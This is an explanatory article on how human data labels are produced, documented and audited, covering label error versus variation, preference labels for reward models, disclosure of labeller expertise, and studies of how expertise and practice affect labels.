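# Human data labelling: unknown expertise, inconsistent judgements and the effects of relabelling

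## What a label records and what it leaves out

Data labelling means attaching answers to items of data so that developers can use those answers to train or test a machine-learning model. The items may be photographs, X-rays, search results, comments or whole conversations. Each answer, or *label*, may be a category such as "spam", a number on a scale, a box around a pedestrian, or a choice between two texts. A *labeller* is a person who assigns labels (many papers say annotator or rater). Some labellers are specialists, such as radiologists, and many others do small paid tasks through online platforms. Increasingly, labellers check labels that a model has suggested instead of labelling items from scratch. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) describe this shift in *The Consensus Trap*.

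Munir and colleagues argue that the finished labels, which developers often call "ground truth", are manufactured through a series of human choices rather than measured directly. Many of these choices are invisible to whoever uses the data later. They are ordinary choices, such as which items to include, how to word the instructions and what to do when two labellers disagree. A small dataset is enough to show where they are made.

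### From comments to a classifier

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A company that runs a discussion forum for players of an online game wants a moderation classifier, a model that labels each new comment "harmful" or "not harmful". To train one, the team takes 1,000 comments from the forum's archive and hires three labellers, A, B and C, who will each label all 1,000 in the same order.

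Before labelling starts, the team writes a *guideline*, which tells labellers how to decide. Version 1 is a single sentence: mark a comment harmful if it insults or threatens someone. After some days, the labellers complain that players constantly insult each other without meaning it, so the team issues version 2, which adds that friendly teasing between players is not harmful. By then A has finished 300 comments, C has finished 350, and B, who works fast, has finished 600. Nobody rechecks these comments against version 2.

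The labellers hand in 3,000 labels, but the team needs 1,000, because ordinary training code expects one answer per item. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) names three usual ways to combine labels: a majority vote, an average (where the labels are numbers), and *adjudication*, which settles disagreements through discussion or a further labeller's decision. The team uses a majority vote. A, B and C agree on 850 comments and split two to one on the other 150. The finished file has 200 harmful comments and 800 harmless ones, but it doesn't show that for 70 of the 200, one of the three labellers chose harmless.

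The team then trains the model on 700 of the comments. For each one, the model computes a probability that the comment is harmful, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the stored label more probable. The team keeps the other 300 comments out of training and uses them as a test. Here the stored labels act as *reference labels*, which developers treat as correct when they score something else. If the classifier matches 270 of the 300, the team reports an accuracy of 90%. That figure is a sound measure of how often the classifier agrees with the majority of A, B and C, who worked under two versions of a guideline. But if two of the three tend to make the same mistake, a classifier that has learned to make it too is marked correct. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) makes the general point that the assumption of one right label per item shapes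 the data, the training and the evaluation, so the evaluation can't be relied on to expose it.

A few months later, a moderator notices that the classifier keeps flagging harmless jokes, looks through the training comments and changes some labels. This is *relabelling*: replacing or adding to an existing label after a second look. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) describes methods that flag an item when labellers disagree about it, when it breaks a rule, or when a model's prediction conflicts with the human label. A person can then review the item. Relabelling doesn't always correct a mistake, because a label that was right when it was made can become outdated. *FROTE* (2022), by Alkan, Wei and colleagues, gives the example of a lender that changes its loan policy. The historical approvals correctly reflect the old policy, so someone must either relabel them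 by hand, which is expensive, or write the new policy as explicit rules and use those to adjust the data.

### One row of the file

Here is comment 412, one of the 700 in the training set, as the finished file stores it.

| Item | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 412 | "Nice try, goblin. Back to your cave." | harmful |

And here is what happened on the way to that label.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
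| Label | not harmful | harmful | harmful (at first: not harmful) |
| Relevant knowledge | plays the game, where "goblin" is a type of character | has never played | has never played |
| Guideline | version 2 | version 1 | version 2 |
| Doubt | none | none | a good deal |
| Discussion | none | none | asked the team lead, who replied that doubtful comments count as harmful |

The vote was two to one for "harmful", and the one labeller who knew what the word meant was outvoted. B was answering a different question from the other two, because version 1 had no exception for teasing. C leaned the other way until the team lead sent a message. If C had not asked, or if B had worked more slowly, the row might well have had the opposite label and looked just as reliable. Row 413 could be a death threat on which all three labellers agreed within two seconds, and its entry has exactly the same form.

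How much of this information users can see depends on what the dataset's makers release, and Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. Most commonly, a dataset has only the combined label. Some datasets give the share of labellers behind each answer, which for comment 412 would be two thirds "harmful". This shows that the labellers disagreed, but not whether the same person dissents every time. Others list each labeller's answers under an anonymous code, so users could see that A often disagrees with B and C. The most detailed releases also describe the labellers' backgrounds, which would include A's experience with the game if the dataset's makers had asked about it.

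Even the fullest of these, as described, would omit the guideline version and the team lead's message. Plank asks dataset makers to keep whatever else they can for each item, such as how long a labeller took and whether the labeller felt unsure. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a set of questions for dataset makers that starts with earlier decisions, such as how they framed the task and whom they selected for it. It is based on the premise that labellers are not interchangeable, and comment 412 is a fair example. Dataset makers can have good reasons for leaving some of this out. Details about a labeller's background can identify a person, and a company that only wants a working classifier has little immediate use for a record of doubts.

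Still, anyone who receives only the short file cannot tell who the labellers were, what they knew, or whether they meant the same thing by "harmful". Nor can they tell how changing the label on comment 412 now would affect the classifier.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if the company published a full biography of all three labellers, readers would not know how B understood the guideline. Agreement statistics help with the question of meaning, since they measure how often labellers give the same answer, but two people can give the same answer for different reasons (B thought the comment was an insult, C was following a tie-breaking instruction). Changing one label among 700 may make no visible difference to the classifier, or it may change the output on every later comment containing the word "goblin", and the relabelled file does not show which.

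### Error and variation

When a second look turns up a label that seems wrong, there are two quite different things it might be.

Comment 88 reads "Does anyone know when the servers come back up?" A and C mark it not harmful. B hits the wrong key and marks it harmful, but would immediately withdraw the label if shown the comment again. This is a *label error*, a label that a careful second look would lead its own labeller to reject or would show to violate the guideline.

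Suppose comment 640 reads "You're being ridiculous", an example from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026). A and B let it pass, and C marks it harmful. If asked again next month, each gives the same answer, because C draws the line between bluntness and insult in a different place from the other two, and the guideline doesn't specify where it should go. This is *label variation*, which means different labels for one item that each rest on a defensible reading of the item or the task. Researchers also call it "human label variation", a term Plank proposed in preference to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views involved can't all hold.

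The two comments have the same vote tally, with one dissenter each, so telling them apart means going back to the labellers. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to define a labelling error. Its labellers explain each label in a sentence and later judge whether each explanation, including their own, makes sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of its explanations still convinces the person who wrote it.

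That strict test misses some errors. A labeller who has misread the guideline will probably misread it the same way next month and stand by the label. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, count misread instructions as errors alongside misclicks. This seems right, so the definition above also treats a label as an error if it contradicts the guideline. But that only works where the guideline is clear. B's label on comment 412 was correct under version 1 and is doubtful under version 2, and only B can settle whether it is an error or variation. If someone told B what "goblin" means in the game, B might withdraw the label, which would make it an error. Or B might say that "back to your cave" is demeaning whatever the other player's character is, which would make it variation.

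Chew and colleagues put the distinction into symbols, borrowing from the theory of measurement. Write $\mu_{ij}$ for what labeller $i$ sincerely takes to be the right label for item $j$. Then

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the reading that labellers in general share and $\delta_{ij}$ is this labeller's own steady departure from it. (Labels are categories, so the plus sign is a way of keeping the parts separate and not literal arithmetic.) The label that the labeller actually gives depends on three further things: how hard the item is for anybody, $\beta_j$; the labeller's lasting habits, such as a tendency to miss sarcasm, $\rho_i$; and whatever happened on that particular occasion $t$, tiredness or a slip of the finger, $\sigma_{ijt}$. C's view of "You're being ridiculous" belongs to $\delta$. B's wrong key belongs to $\sigma$. A single stored label is the joint product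 of all five, and there is no way to work backwards from it. Separating them takes several labellers per item, and ideally the same labeller on the same item more than once, which is exactly the information that the majority vote threw away.

Relabelling comment 88 corrects B's slip, but relabelling comment 640 overwrites C's defensible reading with another. If the team logs both changes as "errors fixed", it will overcount its errors, and its guideline will still be unclear about where bluntness ends.

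### Preference labels

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in part from labels of a different kind. For most requests nobody can write down the one correct reply, so developers show a labeller two replies and ask which is better. The answer is a *preference label*. Lambert (2025) sets out the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. From many such comparisons the developers train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a request and a reply and outputs a single score, $r$. It treats the probability that a labeller prefers reply 1 to reply 2 as

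$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the replies people chose come out ahead of the ones they rejected. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. The labellers never see most of the replies that their judgements end up shaping.

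A preference label leaves out even more than the label "harmful" does. Lambert points out that the chosen reply only has to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong. Some developers have collected preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one reply to strongly favouring the other, and then reduced the scale to a choice between the two for training, so that slight and strong preferences became the same label. Labellers may also choose for different reasons, such as accuracy, brevity or warmth. Xu and colleagues regard such differences as legitimate variation that the widely used public datasets either merge into one label or never collect, because they asked only one person about each pair.

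Models now supply many of these preferences. According to Lambert, a human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026 and a model's costs less than a cent, though leading laboratories still regard their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also lists as an open question whether professional labellers who are told which qualities to prefer follow those instructions or their own values.

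## Finding out who labelled the data and what they knew

The finished file in the forum example did not show who the labellers were or what they knew. To find out, an auditor has to consult the labelling records. The developer may hold some, the firm that supplied the labellers may hold others, and some may no longer exist.

### Which records to ask for

The auditor first has to decide what knowledge the task needed. A medical degree is good evidence that someone can read a discharge letter, but it doesn't show that they can recognise teasing between gamers. The next step is to ask for the following records.

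| Record | What an auditor can check with it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment: advertisement, entry requirements, name of the supplier | What kind of person the project wanted, and who did the hiring | Whether the people hired met the requirements |
| Qualification test: questions, pass mark, attempts, scores | Whether the test covered the knowledge the task needed | Whether the person who passed also did the work |
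| Training: materials, dates, feedback | Whether labellers practised and heard about their mistakes | Whether they later kept to what they had learned |
| Pay and time per item | Whether there was time to read the item, and whether the pay rewarded speed | What the labeller did with the time |
| A code for each labeller | How many people took part, and how much each of them did | Who they are |
| Guideline versions, with dates | Which instructions were in force for each label | How the labeller understood them |
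| Individual labels, with timestamps | Who disagreed with whom, and on which items | Why they disagreed |

An auditor can learn more from several of these records together than from any one of them alone. From the labeller codes, the timestamps and the date of version 2, an auditor of the forum data could work out, without learning anyone's name, that 1,250 of the 3,000 labels (300 from A, 600 from B and 350 from C) date from version 1. Because all three labellers took the comments in the same order, the votes on the first 300 comments all follow version 1, the votes on the last 400 all follow version 2, and the votes on the 300 in between, including comment 412, mix the two.

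Test results need some arithmetic too. Suppose a qualification test has ten yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of eight. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, of which 45 have exactly eight right, 10 have nine right and one has all ten, so someone who guesses throughout passes with probability

$$\frac{45 + 10 + 1}{1024} \approx 5.5\%.$$

With three attempts, each on fresh questions, the chance of passing by guessing rises to about 15.5%. A supplier that tested 1,000 applicants who knew nothing would therefore pass about 155 of them as qualified labellers. An auditor needs the number of attempts and failures as well as the list of people who passed.

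Time per item is mainly useful for detecting ratings made too quickly. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes for a 600-word medical answer, so a rater who responds after 20 seconds has not read all of it. A longer time doesn't show expertise, because a careful doctor and a puzzled layperson might both take five minutes.

### What research papers report

Few auditors get to see such records, and most of the measured evidence concerns what researchers write about their labellers in published papers. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) examined 164 papers on classifying Twitter posts, most of them preprints. Five students read each paper independently and recorded, among other things, who the labellers were, whether they had received definitions or examples, and whether they had been trained. The team discussed disagreements, and at least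 two members then rechecked every paper. Of the 74 papers for which researchers had collected new human labels, 18 had no information on who the labellers were and 63 had none on training.

Geiger and colleagues counted something as training only if labellers could ask questions or get feedback, so a video or a written scheme didn't qualify, but they accepted any claim of expertise. Students who spoke both Hindi and English counted as "experts / professionals" for labelling tweets in the two languages. That is reasonable for the task, but it means that not all 16 papers in this category relied on specialists in the usual sense.

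A follow-up by Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, covered 200 papers from 2013 to 2018, drawn at random from the life sciences, the physical sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. Only 45 involved new human labels. Of these, 19 did not identify the labellers, 38 gave no information on training, and 31 did not make clear whether more than one person had labelled each item. Some papers on land use cited a well-known classification guide in detail but did not identify who had applied it to the aerial photographs. In another 39 papers, the team had to infer from context that humans had made the labels.

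Both audits cover papers written before chatbots became common. The newest large audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers research in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract 26 kinds of information about 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. To test the method, human readers extracted the same information from 41 papers by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, and two human readers matched each other 79.2% of the time.

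| Audit | Papers examined | New labelling found | Labellers not identified | Nothing on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues (2020) | 164, on Twitter data | 74 papers | 24% | 85% |
| Geiger and colleagues (2021) | 200, many disciplines | 45 papers | 42% | 84% |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 1,603, on language processing | 2,667 tasks | 10% | 81% |

The rows do not form a trend, because the fields and definitions differ. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a looser definition of training, which included earlier hands-on experience with the labelling tool, but still found no mention of training for 81% of tasks. They also picked papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator", so their sample probably favours researchers who take labelling seriously. Some of these labellers may have had excellent training that nobody reported.

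In the newest audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that labeller expertise was reported for 86.5% of tasks, but that figure includes 1,061 tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge. Of the 1,606 tasks where expertise could matter, 1,245, or about 78%, came with some description of it. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the human readers who coded the test papers agreed on the level of expertise only 52.1% of the time. If careful readers with the full paper can't agree on whether the labellers were experts, the description is probably too vague to be of much use.

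A similar problem affects the figures for labellers' education. The share of tasks with education reported rose from 22% in 2018–2021 to 47% in 2022–2025, but the model was instructed to count education as reported whenever a paper described the labellers as experts. If the model always followed that rule, then without those tasks the share rose only from about 3% to about 10%.

There has been some progress. Between the same two periods, the share of tasks with usable guidelines available rose from 20% to 40%, and the share with a specific rate of pay rose from 18% to 32%. In 2022, the main conferences in the field introduced a checklist that includes questions about labelling. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting afterwards, and the earlier improvement slowed. They also found that researchers describe their labellers less fully when they use the labels to evaluate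 a model's output than when they use them to build a dataset. This is unfortunate because a paper's main claim often depends on such an evaluation.

### Commercial labelling

Companies publish much less than researchers do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes preference labels as coming from paid labellers in managed systems, who often work through crowdwork platforms or contractors. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The documents were mostly clear about the form of the labellers' comparisons, but contained little on how the companies had selected and trained the labellers or how the labellers' backgrounds might have affected the data. Recent documents were less open than older ones about how the companies had collected human feedback.

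*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, 34 of which concern the resources that go into a model. Three of the 34 cover the main sources of newly commissioned human data, the instructions to the people who produced it, and those people's pay, location and labour protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34, and Midjourney and Mistral scored none. One company scored all 34, so at least some businesses can evidently disclose more. But even a full score would not show an outsider what the labellers knew, because the short definitions of the three data items do not mention labellers' qualifications, and a company could generally earn a point by stating clearly that a contract forbade it to disclose the information.

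Such contracts are one reason why the records are thin. A developer may hire a data supplier, which may hire a staffing agency to find the labellers. The developer then has the labels and the guideline, the supplier has the test scores, and the agency has the CVs. Nobody needs to combine these records to deliver the data or get paid. Each firm also has a motive for secrecy, since a list of good specialists is valuable to a rival supplier, and a rival developer could tell from the tasks what the next model is learning. Lambert notes that, as a further result, outsiders cannot check whether the finished model behaves as the labellers' instructions specified.

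An account also doesn't reliably identify who did the labelling. A person can pass a qualification test and then lend or sell the account, or several people can share one. The platform's records will then show a single qualified labeller with an unusually long working day. Timestamps can expose obvious cases, such as 20 hours of continuous work or logins from two countries within an hour, but a relative who takes over every afternoon would look normal.

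Developers can also have labellers work outside their field. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported in *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise* that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, had changed its instructions to people who rated Gemini's answers. Raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new instructions, they had to keep prompts that needed specialised knowledge, rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the background. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work.

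That reply is partly fair, because a layperson can judge whether a medical answer is readable. But an analyst could exclude the medical accuracy ratings from people who had said they couldn't judge accuracy only if Google kept each note with its rating. Otherwise, those ratings would be indistinguishable from a doctor's. Google has not published how many ratings came with such a note.

Later news about these raters has mostly concerned their working conditions. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products had lost their jobs. Some raters worked for GlobalLogic directly and others came through further contractors, which workers said paid less for the same work. These are workers' accounts of their jobs and don't measure how accurate the ratings were.

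### Specialists and their credentials

Research projects now recruit more specialists than they used to. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the share of tasks with highly expert labellers rose from 19% in 2018–2021 to 37% in 2022–2025, while the share that relied on crowdworkers fell from 47% to 25%. These figures are based on what papers claim about their labellers, so they depend on what each paper means by "expert".

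Three recent projects show how much the evidence can differ. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of language models in Russian, required labellers to have a relevant education, professional experience and familiarity with language models. Its examples of suitable experience include screenwriting, university lecturing and substantial legal practice. An auditor could check most of these against outside evidence, such as a film credit or a publication.

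*AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act, used six labellers who were law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers. Each had listed regulation as a specialisation, but this was self-reported and could describe either a student who likes the subject or a lawyer who has practised it for years. As further safeguards, a co-author with legal training taught the labellers about the relevant articles, three labellers reviewed each excerpt, and another co-author checked the labels.

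*MedFabric* (2026), a study of how to detect fabricated medical statements, used email to recruit three people with biomedical training and paid them $50 an hour. The researchers collected identifying information only to confirm each person's background and then discarded it, so nobody can repeat the check.

Recording how labellers' credentials were checked is useful because some checks are much stronger than others. A recruiter can accept a CV, ask for a copy of a diploma, or look up a medical licence in a public register. An entry in the register is much harder to fake, although the recruiter still has to confirm that the applicant is the person named in it. None of these checks shows that a cardiologist can label skin lesions well. A test on a few items from the actual task is better evidence of that than any certificate.

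### Labellers who use AI

Even a perfect credential check cannot show whether the labeller made the judgement. If a verified doctor pastes the item into a chatbot and copies the answer, the record correctly shows who submitted the label, but the judgement came from a model. This is especially harmful when developers want human labels as an independent check on models, because the labels may come from the model being checked.

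Most of the measured evidence that crowdworkers use language models comes from writing tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed people on an online research platform, and 34% reported using a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The second figure is self-reported, so it may be too low if people were reluctant to admit it.

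Neither figure measures how often people use chatbots for labelling. Consulting a chatbot saves much more effort for someone who has to write a paragraph justifying a legal judgement than for someone who only has to click "harmful" or "not harmful". But chatbot use is also much harder to detect when the label is a click. A keystroke log records a block of pasted text, but it doesn't show whether someone read a chatbot's answer in another window before making a choice. Pasted text isn't proof of chatbot use either, since some people draft their answers in a word processor and paste them in.

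Where a project allows AI help or supplies suggested labels, the record should include the suggestion, the version of the model that made it, and whether the labeller changed it. Otherwise, later readers may not know whether a label came from a person or a model. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) had specialists read 100 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference and record how the datasets were made. A second specialist checked each record. The team then reviewed 100 of the checked entries and found that 26% were still wrong. In a substantial portion of the errors, the specialists had mistaken human-written labels for machine-generated ones.

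### Documentation schemes and the AI Act

Several templates exist for recording this information from the start. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, proposes the datasheet, a list of open questions about why and how a dataset was created, what it contains, and who distributes and maintains it. Bender and Friedman's data statements, designed for language data, put more emphasis on the labellers' backgrounds. CrowdWorkSheets, the question list by Díaz and colleagues mentioned earlier, covers the labelling itself in the most detail, with further questions about the platform and pay, the analysis of the labels, and the release and upkeep of the dataset.

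All of these rely on the dataset's makers to give full answers, and Winata and colleagues argue that many give superficial ones. Their scheme, DataRubrics, turns the questions into categories that a reviewer or a language model can apply to a finished paper. Three of its ten dimensions cover the labellers, including their relevant expertise; the guideline and its examples; and who checked the labels and how. Whoever applies the scheme must give a reason for each answer and point to the passage that supports it, which should make vague descriptions easier to spot. But DataRubrics can only assess what is in the paper, so it would rate a false claim of expertise as highly as a true one.

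The European Union's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 10 requires suitable data-governance practices for training, validation and test data, including practices for annotation and labelling. Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, including where the data came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and the labelling procedures. Neither text expressly requires a record of labellers' qualifications. A provider could perhaps describe its labelling procedures adequately without one, but the omission would be hard to defend for a system that depends on medical judgement.

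These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Even then, the public may see little of the technical documentation, because it is for regulators. Separate duties apply to general-purpose language models.

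### Privacy

Labellers may have good reasons to object to this record-keeping. Someone who labels violent or political material may not want their name attached to it, and a contractor looking for their next job may not want their error rate made public. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want more reporting but warn against collecting sensitive personal details that the task doesn't require.

However, most of the checks described above don't need a name. A code such as "labeller 7" is enough to count the labellers, follow one person's answers across items, match that person to a test score, and identify the guideline version in force. *MedFabric*, for example, releases its records under the codes annotator_a, annotator_b and annotator_c.

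A code alone does not guarantee anonymity. As an example of thorough reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint a description of 14 labellers who marked online attacks in comments from Singapore. It gives totals for gender, age group, nationality and ethnicity, and shows that only one labeller identified as being from the island of Flores. That is fairly harmless as a total, but if the dataset listed the same details next to each labeller's code, colleagues could easily recognise that person and then read every label they had given. Dataset makers can reduce the risk by publishing backgrounds only as totals, or by attaching to each code only the facts that the task requires, such as "fluent in Indonesian". They can also use new codes for every project, so that nobody can trace a labeller from one dataset to the next.

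Codes don't let anyone recheck a credential, because that requires the person's identity. The dataset's makers have to either delete the identity, as the *MedFabric* team did, or leave it with a party that both sides trust, such as a university or an independent auditor. That party could confirm that labeller 7 held a medical licence on the day of the work without revealing whose licence it was. Makers who prefer deletion can still record what they checked, when, and against which register. This record contains no personal details and gives later users more information than the word "expert".

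## Choosing labellers: what expertise and practice change

After checking candidates' credentials, a project still has to work out whose labels will be best. The word "expert" is little help, because people use it to mean three different things.

A psychologist who studies online abuse would bring *subject knowledge* to the forum team, and might recognise the start of a grooming attempt that everyone else takes for friendliness. Labeller A, who plays the game, has *familiarity with the data*. Someone who has labelled several hundred comments under version 2 has *practice with the guideline*, and can apply the exception for teasing without looking it up. One person may have all three, but none of them guarantees the others. For example, a psychologist who doesn't know the game could easily take "goblin" in comment 412 for an insult.

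### How to test for each kind

Subject knowledge is the easiest kind of expertise to test, because most fields have plenty of questions with settled answers. An examiner can ask a candidate some of these questions even if the candidate has never seen the project's items or guideline.

Testing the effect of familiarity with the data requires the same people to label two sets of items from one field, one they know closely and one they don't. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They hired five specialists, most of them computer scientists, to judge research reports written by AI systems, and compared their judgements with a language model's. In one round, four of the specialists picked existing questions from their own area. In another, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately and judged the answers. The model's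 overall preferences matched the specialists' in 65.0% of pairs for the existing questions and 57.3% for the new ones. When the model's judgement of whether a passage was relevant differed from theirs, the specialists deferred to it more readily on the existing questions.

This suggests that people judge differently when they know the particular material, even if their degrees stay the same. But the two rounds used different questions and slightly different AI systems, and with only 60 pairs in one round and 75 in the other, a gap of eight points could easily be chance. A cleaner test would have each specialist judge answers to their own questions and to questions from a colleague in the same field.

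A proper test of whether practice with the guideline changes people's labels needs two groups. One labels the same items before and after a few weeks of work, and the other labels them twice with the same gap but does no labelling in between. The second group is needed because people change their answers anyway. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten people who compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

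### Restaurant reviews: four sources of labels

Most comparisons of experts with other people mix the three kinds. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four sources of labels for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simpler of two tasks, labellers chose which topics the reviewer judged in each sentence (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether each judgement was positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the thing judged, such as "the pasta".

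The crowdworkers came from the platform Prolific, earned £9 an hour and labelled one batch of 200 sentences each. The students, mostly from computing courses, worked for course credit. Three people from the group labelled each batch, and a majority vote settled the final labels. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, labelled every sentence five times, and a majority vote again settled the labels. The "expert" was one doctoral student who had helped to curate the original dataset. This student reviewed the existing labels for the harder task, keeping 1,333, changing 92 and removing 10. The researchers then derived the expert labels for the simpler task from this review.

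Donhauser and colleagues trained models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences, for which two experienced labellers had supplied reference labels. The table gives both agreement and model performance as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a set of labels leaves something out or adds something extra. The model in the table is Llama 3.1 8B.

| Source of labels | Agreement, simpler task | Agreement, harder task | Trained model, simpler task | Trained model, harder task |
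|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | one person only | one person only | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the simpler task, it hardly mattered who did the labelling. On the harder one, a model trained on the expert's labels scored six points higher than one trained on the crowdworkers' labels, and with two older kinds of model the gap was about nine and thirteen points. The crowdworkers had often marked half a sentence when, under the guideline, they should have marked only two words.

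Agreement was a poor guide to which labels were useful. The language model's labels agreed almost perfectly across five runs of the same prompt, as one would expect, but they didn't produce the best Llama model on either task. The students had the lowest agreement on the simpler task because two of them had misread the guideline and marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. In two of the five batches, average agreement fell to about 51, roughly what would result if two students agreed at 85 and a third agreed with each of them at only 34. The majority vote probably removed most of the damage, since the model trained on the students' labels did as well as any other. The researchers then added a warning to the crowdworkers' screens, so the two groups didn't work under quite the same conditions.

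This comparison can't show what kind of expertise helped, so it doesn't establish that experts are worth paying for on hard tasks. Everyone involved had presumably eaten in a restaurant, so the doctoral student's advantage was more likely to be knowing the dataset and its conventions, such as whether "the friendly waiter" or only "waiter" counts as the marked phrase. The two people who made the reference labels had settled many such conventions while they worked, and the student followed the updated guideline. A model trained on the student's labels may therefore have scored well partly because it had learned the conventions used in the test.

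The two reference labellers also provide some evidence that practice helps. They compared notes and refined the guideline after each of five batches, and their agreement on the harder task rose from 63.3 in the first batch to 77.0 in the last. Part of that gain must come from the better guideline. The crowdworkers had no such chance to improve, because each could do only one batch.

### The same texts before and after a month of labelling

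Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) designed a study to measure the effect of practice directly. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, 25 people labelled 1,021 AI-written dialogues in which somebody tries to influence a teenager. The labellers looked for 20 techniques, such as flattery or "door in the face", which means asking for something large so that a smaller request seems reasonable. They also described in their own words the influencer's intentions, the teenager's reaction and the possible consequences.

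Ten of the labellers counted as experts (five psychologists and five communication specialists), and fifteen did not (five teenagers, five parents and five teachers). One person from each of the five groups labelled every dialogue. Each labeller spent a week on 30 dialogues, two weeks on about 175 others, and a final week relabelling the original 30 from scratch. The five sets of 30 give 150 dialogues labelled both before and after the main work.

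The clearest result is that labellers kept, on average, only 65% of their original technique labels. They kept 75% for "door in the face", which has an obvious pattern, but only 40.8% for "liking", which they often replaced with a more specific technique. Comparing only the total number of technique labels would have missed these changes, because it barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816.

It is much harder to say whether the new labels were better. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. Over all 25 people it rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant. Experts were also more consistent with their own earlier labels (0.514, against 0.394 for the others). They now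 listed 3.27 consequences per text, up from 2.28, while the non-experts' count hardly changed.

The labellers felt they had improved. They took less time per text in the second round (5.9 minutes on average, down from 6.6) and were surer of their answers, but they found the work more demanding and thought less of their own performance. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a stage of learning in which people start to notice their mistakes. The labellers could also have been bored with 30 dialogues they had already labelled.

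The team also used the early and late labels to teach language models to find the techniques, and scored the models against the labels from the main phase. The score was the number of techniques that appeared in both the model's answer and the reference labels, divided by the number that appeared in either. With 30 labelled dialogues in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.5214 with the early labels and 0.5363 with the late ones, a gain of 0.0149. With three dialogues, the gain was only 0.0011. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team trained on the labels, scored 0.0069 higher with the late labels than with the early ones.

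Those gains are all in the same direction, but the reference labels came from the same 25 people. The team also held a question-and-answer session after the first round, so the early labels were made before it and the main and late labels after it. If the session or the work itself had changed everyone's habits without making anyone more accurate, the late labels would still have matched the main phase better than the early ones did. The advantage also became negligible when the team counted a technique as present if two of the five labellers had marked it, instead of three.

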